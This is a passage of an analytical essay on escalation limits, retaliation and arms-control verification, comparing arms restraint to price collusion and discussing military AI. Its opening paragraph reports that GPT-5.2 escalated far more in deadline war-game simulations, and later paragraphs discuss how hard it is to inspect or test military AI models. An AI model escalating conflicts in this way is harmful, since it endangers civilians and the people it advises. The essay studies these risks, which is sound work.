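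An aggressor could use the pause to hold on to captured ground or bring up more forces. It might also strike just before the pause began. Payne's deadline games suggest this is a real danger, since GPT-5.2's median peak rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, and it won six of its eight deadline games. The comparison is loose, because those deadlines ended the whole contest and came with different crisis scenarios.

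The only rule that directly limits response rates is one requiring each side to do less damage in reply than it suffered. If both sides keep to a response rate of 0.8, the tenth reply is about a tenth the size of the opening strike. This margin also allows for some misjudgment, since both sides could overestimate the damage they had suffered by up to 25% before the conflict began to grow.

The duty's weakness is that it restricts replies but not new attacks. If A does 100 units of damage to B every week and B always replies with 80, B suffers 1,000 in ten weeks and inflicts 800. Each attack may still be worth only 30 to A, so a reply of 80 is more than enough to deter it. But if each attack is worth 90 to A, the duty prevents B from replying strongly enough to deter it.

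A state may also be reluctant to go first. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive forces differ and neither has the advantage. He argues that a defensive advantage, which Jervis expects to ease the dilemma, makes reassurance harder. It encourages every state to adopt defensive forces, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to stand out.

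### When retaliation keeps the peace

The profits of the two sellers with a cost of 2 could also describe the payoffs of two armed rivals, where charging 8 corresponds to holding back and charging 6 to building more missiles. Each rival gets 30 if both hold back, 24 if both build, and 36 if it builds alone. The threat to build if the other side does can sustain restraint, just as the threat of a price war sustains a price of 8.

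The folk theorem applies to both cases, and a regulator can't tell from the payoffs which one to prevent, because the difference is in how the restraint affects other people. Restraint among sellers raises prices for customers, but restraint between rivals makes their citizens and neighbours safer.

A general ban on retaliation would therefore remove what enforces many arms control agreements. If each rival had to behave the same way whether or not the other had cheated, each would gain 6 by building, and both would end up with 24. A training penalty on conditional responses, such as the one in CURB, could have the same effect if a developer applied it to software that advises on arms control. A designer has to decide which kind of mutual restraint is harmful before choosing the penalty.

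Armed rivals who retaliate against violations also have to allow for mistakes. If there is a 5% chance each week that one side mistakes an accident for a violation, and both sides respond to any violation by retaliating permanently, their restraint will last only 20 weeks on average. Rivals who punish briefly and then return to restraint can recover from a false alarm, provided the punished side recognises that the punishment is limited and does not retaliate.

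### Checking compliance without a regulator

A competition authority can demand a seller's records, test its software and collect a fine. Two nuclear powers may have no such authority above them, so each has to find a way to verify that the other is complying.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Experts developed a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. The New START treaty, which set major limits on US and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

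AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector. Fujimoto and Benz explain that researchers cannot yet examine a model's internal workings and produce evidence of future harm that all experts would accept. Testing a copy of the model would help, but a state has good reason not to share one. A regulator can calculate the best plan against a frozen pricing program to learn whether the program's threats work, but the same calculation against a military program would show an enemy how to defeat it. Even with a copy, inspectors would need to run many tests, because the models in the benchmark often changed their answers.

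Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for formal limits on military AI. They point to confidence-building measures, such as openness about research and development, which reduce risk without requiring either side to give up a capability. Such measures could make an accident easier to recognise, but they would not stop a state that wanted to escalate.

For now, agreements can more easily cover what outsiders can observe, such as the number of missiles, the use of a particular weapon or the time between strikes. A duty to respond to each strike with a smaller one is much harder to verify, because both sides have to agree on who struck first and how large each strike was. Pakistan denied the drone attack in May 2025, so the two sides could not have agreed on these facts.
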